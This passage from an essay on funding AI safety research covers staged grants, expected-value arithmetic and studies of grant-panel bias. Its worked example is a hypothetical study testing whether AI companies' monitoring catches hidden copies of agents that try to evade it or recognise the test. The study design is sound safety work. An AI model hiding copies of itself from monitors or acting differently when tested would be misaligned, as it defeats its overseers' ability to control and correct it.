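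Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers new organisations $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, then $2 million to $20 million, then $20 million to $200 million or more. Established groups can raise such sums too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI won commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025.

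AI safety as a whole is on the top rung, but not every proposal in the field should start there. Two researchers with an untested idea still need a scoping study. A funder should also be willing to move down the ladder. If several teams find nothing to worry about, the funder can reduce a large programme to an annual review without implying that the original decision was a mistake.

### A worked example in two stages

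Suppose two researchers want $2.2 million to test whether AI companies' monitoring would find hidden copies of agents. The funder offers $200,000 for a nine-month scoping study first and agrees on conditions with them before paying anything.

The funder will provide the other $2 million if all of these are true:

- At least one AI company has given the researchers access to its monitoring.
- The researchers have planted 50 hidden copies in a realistic test, along with 50 harmless programs that look similar, and the results show which kinds of copy the monitoring misses.
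- Somebody with authority at the company has stated in writing what result would make it change the monitoring.
- An independent team has reviewed the test and agrees that a poor result would indicate a real weakness.

The funder will stop funding the work if no company grants access within six months, or if the agents recognise the test so often that their behaviour is uninformative. It will also stop if the monitoring finds nearly all the copies, even when the agents try hard to hide them, and raises few false alarms. The researchers should publish that result and describe it as a success. They have an incentive to find bad news if reporting good news ends their funding.

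The $2 million comes in two payments, with a review after a year. The researchers receive the second payment only if another team has reproduced the main result and the company has either acted on it or explained why it hasn't. Somebody who didn't choose the project should run the review, because people who approve a grant tend to defend it.

Funding projects in stages saves money, but it can also stop good ones. Suppose 30% of such proposals would work, and the scoping study passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest.

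1. The chance that a proposal passes is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%.
2. The average cost per proposal is $200,000 + 0.41 × $2 million, or $1.02 million.
3. The chance that a proposal passes *and* works is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%.

With $20 million, a funder that skipped the scoping study and paid $2 million for each project could support ten and expect three to work. A funder that paid in stages could start on about 20 proposals and expect five to work.

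This advantage depends on having enough proposals. If only ten are available and the funder has plenty of money, funding in stages reduces the expected number of successes from 3 to 2.7. It saves nearly $10 million, but a funder who believed each success was worth hundreds of millions would skip the stages. A wealthy funder with few applicants should therefore make the first stage easy to pass or let people who fail try again.

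### How panels treat unusual proposals

The conditions help only if the proposal gets past the review panel. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues published *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, which describes an experiment in medical research funding. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers to score. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own speciality.

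Some of those novel proposals may have deserved their low scores, since new ideas often fail. The experiment couldn't settle this because it didn't compare the scores with how the projects later turned out. But the finding about specialists is still useful for choosing a panel. Specialists may mark down a proposal in their own field for faults they wouldn't notice in another. A panel of only AI researchers could be too hard on work about AI, while one without any could miss an obvious mistake.

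Discussion can make panels more cautious still. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues showed reviewers in two grant competitions scores that were higher or lower than their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. So if the first person to speak laughs at a proposal, the others may mark it down without finding anything wrong with it. A chair can reduce this effect by collecting written scores and reasons before anybody speaks.

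*Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2022) looked at 49 scientific journals and found that papers combining sources in unusual ways were more likely to be accepted. But journal reviewers can read the results, while grant reviewers have to imagine them, so a strange idea may be easier to publish than to fund.

Some funders let one person approve a grant even if everyone else doubts it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Any odd proposal, including a nonsensical one, therefore has about 40 chances of finding a supporter, which makes this a sensible way to fund scoping studies but a poor way to fund large programmes.

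A panel is probably dismissing a proposal wrongly if:

- its members can't state the claim in words that the applicant would accept;
- their objections are about who else believes the claim, or how it would look in a newspaper;
- they reject a version of the danger that the applicant didn't propose, such as robots with guns;
- they demand proof that the danger is real before paying anyone to find out;
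- nobody can name a result that would change their minds.

The signs that a panel is funding nonsense are different:

- The discussion keeps returning to how many people might die, and hardly touches on what the researchers would do on a Monday morning.
- Any result, including no result, would count as support for the theory.
- The budget is large because the danger is large, although nobody has tried the method on a small scale.
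- All the referees are friends of the applicant, or depend on the same funder.
- The last grant ended with a call for more research, and so did the one before.

A panel normally finds out when it has funded a wasted study, because the final report is disappointing, but it learns that it wrongly rejected a proposal only if somebody else does the work. A funder can partly correct for this by keeping rejected proposals, with the reasons, and asking a new panel to reread a sample of them five years later.
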